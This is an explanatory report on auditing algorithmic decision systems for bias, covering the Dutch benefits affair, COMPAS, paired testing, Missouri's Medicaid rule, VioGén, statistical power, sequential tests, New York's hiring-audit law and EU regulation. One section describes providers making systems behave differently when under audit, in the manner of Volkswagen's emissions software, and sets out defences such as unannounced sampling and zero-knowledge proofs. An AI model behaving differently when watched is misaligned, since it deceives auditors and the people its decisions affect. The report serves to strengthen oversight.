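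Requiring stricter proof would have prevented some of these payments, but it would also have excluded parents whose files were incomplete through no fault of their own. Assessing actual losses is also slow. By the start of 2026 the government had completed nearly all its individual assessments and was turning to claims for additional damages, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). One foundation that handles such claims completes about 300 a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month to make an offer to everyone entitled to additional damages by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

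The hardest cases concern families whose children the authorities took into care. A family's debts may have contributed to a removal, but so may other problems, and separating them requires going back through each file. The government had promised to review all of these removals, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for the time being. Courts can still examine harm to children one family at a time. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a court judgment, published on 25 November 2026, that held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children.

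### What European law requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act should make future investigations easier. High-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and for decisions on public benefits, must automatically log events throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. The Act doesn't require model version attestation, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun think its rules point toward such a requirement. Simple rules written entirely by people, like the flowchart in Arkansas, probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

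The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A deployer that discovers one must inform both the provider and the authorities. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so discrimination can qualify even if nobody is injured. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities.

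Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to track and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

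The Dutch affair lasted far longer than six months. Inspectors visited the benefits office in April 2019. If the office had kept logs for only the six-month minimum, they would have gone back to October 2018, the month it removed the nationality indicator. Documentation kept for ten years could have proved that the model had used nationality, but the logs showing which parents it had affected could already have been deleted.

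## How can a system already in use be audited for bias?

An audit can test a running system for bias before anybody complains, whereas an investigation that begins with a victim has to rely on whatever records survive. The audit checks whether the system meets a stated criterion, such as equal error rates for two groups. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that this doesn't require a model that people can understand, as long as the auditor has access to the data, logs and documents around it. The auditor must choose the criterion first, because a system can meet one criterion and fail another on the same data.

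### Two verdicts on COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will offend again. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

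| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and found that COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants but only 23% of the white ones, so it concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, looked instead at the defendants COMPAS had flagged. Of these, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and Northpointe concluded that the score was fair.

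ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that a single auditing tool confirmed both claims. ProPublica divided the number of wrongly flagged Black defendants, 805, by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 who were flagged. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ this much, an imperfect score with equal error rates for both groups on Northpointe's measure will usually have unequal error rates on ProPublica's.

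ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate, matters to defendants who will not reoffend, because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge with a flagged defendant needs to know how far to trust the flag, which is what Northpointe measured. Verma and colleagues write that the ProPublica audit revealed systemic racial bias, but this is true only if the false positive rate is the right criterion. Both audits also used recorded crime as the outcome, so if police catch Black offenders more often than white ones for the same conduct, both sets of figures are wrong.

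An auditor should choose the criterion, the threshold and the label before seeing any results, and say whose mistakes the criterion is meant to limit. Otherwise, either side of a dispute can pick the measure that suits it.

### Invented applicants and accounts

Once the criterion is settled, the choice of method depends mostly on access.

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | Main weakness |
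|---|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | Ability to submit cases | That changing one detail changes the result | Misses unfairness that doesn't depend on that detail |
| Automated test accounts | Ability to open accounts | That a platform treats two profiles differently | Can't show who caused the difference |
| Donated data | Consent of affected people | How real people fare | Volunteers may be untypical |
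| Public-records requests | A public body and a disclosure law | The rule, and what officials knew | Secrecy claims and partial releases |
| Deployer's logs | Cooperation or a legal order | Results for everyone, including staff overrides | Often no record of people's group |
| Model and training data | Cooperation or a legal order | Which inputs and labels the model uses | Doesn't show how staff use the output |

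In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a name that suggests a different ethnic group. Suppose the auditor sends an employer 1,000 such pairs. The employer invites both applicants in 50 pairs, only applicant A in 50, only applicant B in 30, and neither in 870. A's invitation rate is 10% and B's is 8%. The auditor can ignore the 920 pairs in which both applicants got the same result. If fair coin tosses had decided the other 80, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

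An, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea on language models in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, and randomised the applicants' apparent gender and race. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than similarly qualified white men. An and colleagues estimate that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points, depending on the employer's threshold. Detecting effects that small takes thousands of applications, which are much easier to put through a language model than to send to real employers.

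The models in that audit are now out of date, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. An employer's own instructions, threshold and recruiters could remove the gap or widen it. The finding is therefore a reason to audit a hiring tool that uses one of these models, but it can't replace that audit.

Paired tests also miss some kinds of bias. If a model marks down graduates of a college that mostly Black students attend, both applicants in a pair lose the same number of points, so the test detects no bias. The method also works only if outsiders can submit cases. Johnson and colleagues note that nobody outside an agency can freely query a tool that only the agency's social workers operate. An auditor who sent invented claimants to a benefits office would probably be committing fraud.

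Test accounts extend the method to websites that adapt to each visitor. A program opens many accounts, gives them different profiles but the same browsing behaviour, and records what each one sees. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) had 500 simulated men and 500 simulated women visit job websites. Google showed advertisements for a coaching service for highly paid executives 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women. The experiment is good evidence that the profile's gender made a difference, but it can't show whether the advertiser targeted men, Google's software learned to show men the advertisement more often, or other advertisers outbid the service for women.

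Counting each display of an advertisement separately also overstates the evidence. If one account sees the same advertisement 40 times, that is closer to one observation than to 40, so the auditor has to compare accounts rather than individual displays.

### What affected people can supply

If an auditor can't submit invented cases, people the system has scored may be willing to share theirs. This worked well in Missouri, where Medicaid home care serves about 60,000 people, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services. In December 2018 the state published a draft of a new rule for deciding who qualified. Anyone could read the rule's logic, but nobody could tell from it how many people would lose their care. Johnson and colleagues describe how, to estimate the draft's effects, legal aid organisations and outside researchers got home-care nurses to fill in assessments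 for 1,200 patients.

Osman, Paul and Weil report in *Calculated Need* that the draft would have disqualified as many as 66% of the people then eligible. A random sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of less than three percentage points at that level. The patients of nurses who agree to help are not a random sample, but that seems unlikely to explain much of a figure so far above what the state had intended. The state hired the consulting firm Mercer to audit a later version, 2.2, and Mercer found that 19% would lose eligibility. The state then revised the rule again and estimated that the final version, 2.3, would cut off 8% to 9%, but did not have that version audited.

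The coalition tested a proposed rule, so it could get the rule changed before anyone lost care. Afterwards, from October 2021 to October 2024, Missouri staff assessed people under both the old scoring and the new rule and accepted anyone who qualified under either, according to Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Toolkit for Providers and Participants to Understand Missouri's New Eligibility Process* (2024). The state could therefore see whom the new rule would refuse without refusing them, which Arkansas never tried to do.

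When the new rule replaced the old one, a state spokesperson said that nearly 8,000 people could lose care within a year, according to KSMU's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024). That is 13% of 60,000, more than 8% to 9%, although the programme may have grown since the state published the 60,000 figure.

Counting the people who would lose care doesn't show whether they needed it, or whether the rule is harder on one group than another. If the 1,200 patients had been split evenly into two groups, the audit could have reliably detected only a gap of about eight percentage points or more between them.

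The external auditors of VioGén, in Spain, had much less information to work with. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. An officer fills in a questionnaire, a statistical formula turns the answers into a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the woman gets. About 110,000 cases were active in 2026, according to *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas* (Baena, 2026).

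Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit. Officials welcomed the offer but never accepted it, so in 2021 Eticas started an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains that the auditors had no access to the code or the police data. They relied on published research and on the experiences of women who had been through the system, their lawyers and support organisations.

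Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own risk score. A police database would not contain either fact. But women whom auditors find through a support organisation may have had worse experiences than most, and percentages from a small number of interviews are imprecise. With 30 interviews, for example, a finding of 80% would be compatible with a true figure from about 63% to 90%.

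Some of Eticas's other conclusions have weaker support. It cites a 2014 study in which officers left the calculated risk level unchanged 95% of the time, and infers that the software is in effect making the decision. This may be right, but officers who reviewed a case and agreed with the risk level would also leave it unchanged. Eticas also counts 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported their attacker without receiving a risk level that brings police protection. Spain launched VioGén only in 2007, so some of these women may never have had a score. The count also can't give an error rate unless we know how many women received each level and how many of them were attacked.

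AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* is less critical of the system. It describes VioGén's measured performance as reasonable and says hardly anyone thinks women would be safer without it, but adds that the system may have systematically underestimated risk. Only the ministry has the data to determine whether it did. Eticas accepts that external tools can't give conclusive answers, and its strongest argument is that the ministry should let an independent party examine the data.

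The formula is due to change again. In December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment that covers digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry developed it after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. Such an analysis can suggest new warning signs, but to test them the ministry would also need to look at women who were not attacked again, because a sign present in most killings may also be present in most other cases.

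### Records, logs and the model itself

Public-records requests can get an auditor the rule and the discussions behind it. Osman and colleagues used them, along with documents that agencies had released, to compare the home-care rules of five American jurisdictions. In Nebraska, they obtained minutes of meetings in which consultants told officials that the state accepted more people than other states and asked whether it wanted to tighten the rule. An official replied that wrongly refusing someone was the worse mistake. The minutes showed that the high acceptance rate was deliberate, which an auditor could not have learned from the code.

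Agencies often refuse such requests or release only part of what they hold. Washington, DC, would not put its assessment questionnaire online because it was copyrighted, although anyone could buy it from its publisher for $71.95. Johnson and colleagues add that Jordan's government won't reveal which poverty indicators it uses to allocate cash assistance.

If an auditor does get the rule, they can find faults by reading it closely, without any data about people. Missouri's rule is a list of if/then statements that awards points for 39 of the more than 250 questions in the assessment. Osman and colleagues compared it with the regulations it was supposed to implement. The regulations give points for therapy a person is supposed to receive each week. The rule counts only sessions in the past seven days, so somebody who misses a week can get zero points instead of three. The assessment question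 on moving around also excludes stairs. Nursing homes apply the same regulations with a different form that has neither restriction, so a person can qualify for a nursing home more easily than for help at home.

A machine-learning model is harder to read, but an auditor with a copy can experiment on it. At the imaginary benefits office, the auditor could change only the "lodger" entry in each claimant's record and see how far the score moves. The training data would show whether lodgers had more inspections in the past, which might explain why the model learned to score them as riskier. Removing the entry would not guarantee an unbiased model, since rent and address could act as proxies for being a lodger.

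An auditor needs the deployer's logs to see how the office uses the model, because even a perfect copy of the model doesn't show this. The logs can show each score, the threshold on that date, whether the inspector followed the recommendation, and what happened next. The auditor can then check whether inspectors override high scores for some groups more than for others. Logs cover everybody, not just volunteers, so they are usually the best evidence about a system in use. But many organisations keep poor logs, as Verma and colleagues complain, and people's reactions to the system distort the recorded outcomes.

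Logs also often omit ethnicity, so the auditor has to guess it from names or addresses. Wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 10% and 8%, and the auditor mistakenly assigns 20% of each group's members to the other. The rates will appear to be 9.6% and 8.4%, so the gap will appear to be 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.

### How many cases are enough?

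Auditors often need to detect gaps of about two percentage points between groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer selects 10% of men, a rate below 8% for women would be a warning sign.

Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two true selection rates. The number of people an auditor needs in each group is about

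*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups' rates are equal, and the 0.84 sets the power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 10% and 8%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.1636/0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. For 10% and 9%, it is about 13,500, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If the auditor has to guess people's groups and gets 20% wrong, detecting the original two-point gap requires nearly 9,000 people per group.

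Paired tests need fewer applications because the two applicants in each pair have the same qualifications, which reduces the effect of chance differences between people. If results overlap as they did in the example with 1,000 pairs, the auditor needs about 1,570 pairs, or 3,140 applications instead of 6,400, for the same statistical power.

Many employers will never have 3,200 applicants in each group. With 500 per group, an audit has only about a 20% chance of detecting a true gap of 10% for men against 8% for women. The other 80% of such audits would find no significant difference, and the employer might announce that its system had passed. An auditor should therefore report the range of gaps that the data allow. If the observed rates were exactly 10% and 8%, the range would be from about 1.5 points in women's favour to 5.5 points in men's, which shows that the audit has settled very little.

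Bias is harder to detect when the data is split into smaller groups. An employer with 3,200 men and 3,200 women has enough data to compare them, but may have only 200 Black women over 50. Testing every combination of sex, race and age also makes a false alarm more likely, because each extra test can show a difference by chance.

### The trouble with checking every week

One audit can't show that a system will stay fair as it changes, so repeating the test seems sensible, but each repeat raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests each week's new data at the 5% significance level, and the system is perfectly fair. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95^52, or about 7%. The auditor therefore has about a 93% chance of wrongly finding bias at least once, and should expect two or three false alarms over the year.

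If the auditor instead tests all the data collected so far each week, the results overlap and false alarms are less likely. The chance of at least one within a year is still about 32%, and it keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each has to meet a level of about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. But detecting a gap between 10% and 8% in a single week then takes about 7,000 people per group instead of 3,200. The auditor also has to decide in advance how many tests there will be, which makes no sense for a system the office may keep for ten years.

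Sequential tests solve this by letting the auditor look after every new case and stop at any time. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) developed a version for systems in use in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the system is unfair. For each round, the auditor draws one man and one woman at random from the new applicants. If the system selects only the man, the auditor's money grows by a fraction λ. If it selects only the woman, the money shrinks by the same fraction. If it selects both or neither, nothing changes. Write *a* = 1 if the system selects the man and 0 if it does not, and *b* likewise for the woman. Then

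new money = old money × [1 + λ(*a* − *b*)]

If the system selects men and women at equal rates, the game is fair and the auditor's money stays at one dollar on average. Jean Ville proved that the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars in such a game is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even after checking every day for a decade. The auditor may change λ, but must choose it before seeing the next pair.

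If the system selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the money tends to grow, and the best choice of λ is about 12%. An auditor who doesn't know which group the system favours can bet 50 cents on each possibility. The winning bet takes about 3,000 pairs on average to reach 20 dollars, slightly fewer than a single fixed test needs. But about a quarter of such audits would finish within 1,500 pairs, and about one in seven would need more than 5,000. In practice the auditor has to learn a good λ from the data, so the audit takes longer.

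Large gaps can be detected much sooner. If the system selects 10% of men and 4% of women, detecting the gap takes about 260 pairs on average with the best λ. An auditor who had committed to collecting 3,200 men and 3,200 women would let the system keep rejecting women long after the evidence was sufficient.

Chugg and colleagues' method also works when the model changes during the audit, or when some people are more likely to enter the sample than others, provided the auditor knows those probabilities. But given enough time, it will raise an alarm over a gap too small to matter. The auditor can prevent this by betting that the gap exceeds, say, two points, which means replacing *a* − *b* with *a* − *b* − 0.02. If the system is fair for years, the auditor slowly loses money, so a bias that appears later takes longer to detect. Starting again with a new dollar fixes this, but each new dollar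 adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Monitoring a limit under uncertainty

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating every audit of a live system as monitoring for violations of a constraint, for example that selection rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The auditor can't know for certain whether the system has broken the constraint, but keeps estimating the risk that it has, and somebody intervenes when that risk gets too high.

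Acting once the probability of a large gap passes an agreed threshold can lead to different decisions from an ordinary significance test. Suppose this month's data put the gap at three points, with a standard error of one point. A test at the 5% level can't establish that the true gap exceeds two points, so an office relying on that test would do nothing. But if the auditor had no earlier information about the gap, the probability that it exceeds two points is about 84%, so an office that had agreed to act at 80% would act. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Waiting for near-certainty is hard to defend if acting only means sending extra cases to a human reviewer.

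The proposal is a position paper, so it offers a direction rather than a tested system. One recommended method, conformal fairness, builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The method requires the audit data to be exchangeable with the data used to set it up, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Feedback loops can break this condition, because the system's decisions may change who reaches it next year.

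Deciding what to monitor is also hard. Fairness rules such as the four-fifths rule set a numerical threshold, but Vadlamani and colleagues admit that safety has no such agreed definition. They also want to count an audit as a success if its findings lead to an updated model that passes. That seems too generous, because a provider could fix only what the audit measures. A second criterion that the provider doesn't know about would be a useful check.

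### Different behaviour under test

A provider that knows when and how an audit will take place can make its system behave better during it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that controlled emissions differently in tests than on the road. They think the same deception is equally possible with machine learning. An organisation can also improve its results during an audit without changing any software, for example by assigning its most careful staff to the cases being audited.

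The main defence against special treatment of audited cases is unannounced sampling, in which the auditor picks real cases at random after the system has already decided them. If a provider uses a different model from the approved one for 1% of requests, a random check of 300 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one handled by the other model. Independence matters for the same reason, because an auditor whom the provider pays and schedules may not be free to choose the date, the sample or the criterion.

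The auditor then needs to know which model produced each sampled decision, and the provider may not want to share the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. A provider could prove that the approved model produced a particular score from a particular applicant's data while keeping the model secret. Such proofs would also fill a gap in the version records that investigators need after a harm, because a provider's signature on a model doesn't prove that the provider ran that model.

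Producing a proof for every decision would take a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a less demanding scheme by Guo and colleagues, in which the provider commits to a record of all its outputs and gives full proofs only for a random sample. But these proofs show only that the outputs came from the approved model, not whether that model is biased.

### Internal and external auditors

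The organisation's own auditors have the best access. They can inspect the training data, read the logs and have faults fixed before release. Verma and colleagues accept these advantages but note that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. Eticas raises a similar concern about VioGén, because many of the published studies of it come from researchers who helped develop it or have ties to the ministry or the police. This doesn't make the studies wrong, and those researchers know the system better than anyone, but outsiders have had little chance to check their findings.

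External auditors are freer than internal teams to publish bad news and to choose a criterion that the organisation would rather avoid, but they usually have less access and tend to arrive later. Verma and colleagues warn that when an external audit happens after deployment, harm can continue while the organisation works on a remedy. Vadlamani and colleagues add that researchers and ordinary users notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, so an organisation that relies only on internal teams will miss some of it.

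Outsiders also have interests. Eticas sells internal audits to public and private clients, and argues in its report on VioGén that the law should require independent audits of such systems. Upturn, which analysed Missouri's draft with Legal Services of Eastern Missouri, campaigns for universal home care and maintains that no eligibility algorithm can be good. Mercer was working for the state, which had good reason to want few participants to lose their eligibility, but still reported that 19% would.

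In Missouri, the outside audit and the state's own audit worked better together than either would have alone. The outsiders' figure of 66% came before the state decided to commission its own audit, and the state revised the rule after each audit. Its mistake was to stop there, because Mercer's audit covered version 2.2 and the state now uses version 2.3 to decide who gets care.

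## Which laws require audits of systems already in use, and do they work?

A law requiring yearly audits could prevent gaps like the one in Missouri, which did not have its final home-care rule audited. New York City was the first to pass such a law for commercial hiring software, and the EU and some American states have since written their own requirements. So far these laws have produced many documents but little evidence that any system has become less biased.

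### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, reporting the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores people, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

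An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can miss a disparity among the few people a tool selects. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it will invite about 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of about two-thirds. The published audit would show 0.85, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the ratio for interviews is below it.

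Employers decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 30% is covered, but would not be if it swapped the two weights and kept the same software. The law also places no duties on vendors, who usually hold the model and its training data.

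For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. These numbers may be too high, because the researchers drew their sample from a pool that included employers they already knew had published an audit.

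A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, since outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

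The audits that employers publish may be the flattering ones. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational because a single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing bad results could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more.

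Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected a larger set of 116 audits published up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because that study's 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, about 30 in each, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 1,000 Black applicants and half of the most successful group, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.9, but 300 other applicants didn't state their race. If all 300 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.69 if the tool rejected them all and 1.15 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits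 and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, because the missing people can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% could still be below 0.8.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there is too little real data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, so such an audit would clear almost any tool. Employers may also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor, so a firm can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what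 evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city has also enforced the law weakly. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

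The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Handling complaints better will help applicants whose employers admit to using a covered tool. To help other applicants, the department would have to start checking employers' decisions about whether the law applies to them.

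### Old systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits, which it lists as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the data for bias and show that the system conforms to the Act. Providers usually make this assessment themselves, as with hiring software. Among the listed uses, the process involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition.

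The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that postponed the Act's logging rules, also postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system and when it first reached the market.

| System | First on the market | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool for private employers | Before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
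| Hiring tool for private employers | From 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Fraud score for a public benefits office | Before 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| AI safety component in a regulated product for private buyers | Before 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |

AI components of the EU's own large databases have until 31 December 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

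The exemption for old systems in Article 111 of the EU AI Act covers new copies as well as those already installed. A provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. A hiring tool with one customer in November 2027 could therefore be sold to a thousand new employers by 2035 without meeting the Act's rules on bias.

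Much depends on what counts as a significant design change, which the Omnibus doesn't define. A recital in the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so it is hard to say what its provider planned for. Using a hiring tool to decide whom to dismiss would probably count, and a new colour scheme wouldn't. Retraining the model on better data, one of the main ways to correct a bias, might or might not count. For example, when the Dutch benefits office retrained its fraud model in 2018, it dropped nationality, one of several dozen indicators.

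This uncertainty gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone. Suppose a provider discovers in 2028 that its hiring system scores older applicants too low, and that a repair would cost €20,000. If the repair counts as a significant change, the provider must also bring the whole system into line with the Act, which might cost €300,000. Leaving the fault in place costs nothing under the Act. The rule therefore discourages large repairs more than small ones, even though serious faults are the most likely to need large repairs.

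The incentive is limited because discrimination and data protection law still apply to exempt systems, and a provider that never improves its software may lose customers. The exemption is also defensible, since the provider of a ten-year-old system may be unable to produce records of its training data, and forcing users to give up a working tool could do more harm than good. But public authorities face the same difficulty and still have to comply by 2030. A compliance deadline for private systems would preserve most of the exemption's benefits and remove the incentive to put off repairs indefinitely.

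For systems the Act covers, the main duty after sale is post-market monitoring under Article 72. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources, and use it to check that the system still complies. It must describe this monitoring in a written plan. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for systems used in hiring and benefits.

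A flexible plan suits different kinds of systems, but it also lets providers choose convenient measures. A provider that monitored only a hospital model's AUC, for example, could meet its own plan and miss harm to patients. Article 72 also doesn't apply to exempt systems, whose providers never had to test them under the Act.

Two other amendments should make bias easier to find. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, though Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that nobody is obliged to. An auditor who can use real records of ethnicity doesn't have to guess it from names. Bodies that enforce equality law can also ask the authority supervising a system for the system's documentation, and the authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary.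 Much of that documentation may not exist for an exempt system.

### Audits of large platforms

The EU has more experience with audits under another law, the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to society, including discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks each year whether they have met their obligations. Each company pays for its own audit (Google, 2025).

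In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit. When an AI system is part of such a service, the Digital Omnibus makes these risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining the system, although the EU's AI Office can still investigate separately.

The published results look worse when counted by service than by individual opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that of the 19 services audited in 2024, all except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. KPMG (2026), which also audits platforms, counted the opinions in the reports and found that 72% were positive in the first year and 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Each report gives separate opinions on many obligations, so nearly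 every service can fail at least one even if most opinions are positive.

This improvement doesn't show that the platforms became safer. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), also from DSA Observatory, reports that for the duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors looked at whether a platform had documented its process, linked each risk to a remedy and kept its policies in line with the law. A platform could do all three even if its remedies didn't work.

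In the first round, only X received negative opinions on these duties. Auditors declined to give an opinion on some of these duties for providers that the Commission was investigating, so several of the most doubtful cases received no opinion. Some evidence also suggests that the risk assessments have not improved. The campaign groups EPD and Liberties compared the first two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate, according to EPD's *The Digital Services Act*.

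The 2026 risk reports under the Digital Services Act have just come out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes such reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Its publisher has built a searchable library of them. New York City, by contrast, keeps no public register of hiring audits, and employers sometimes replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

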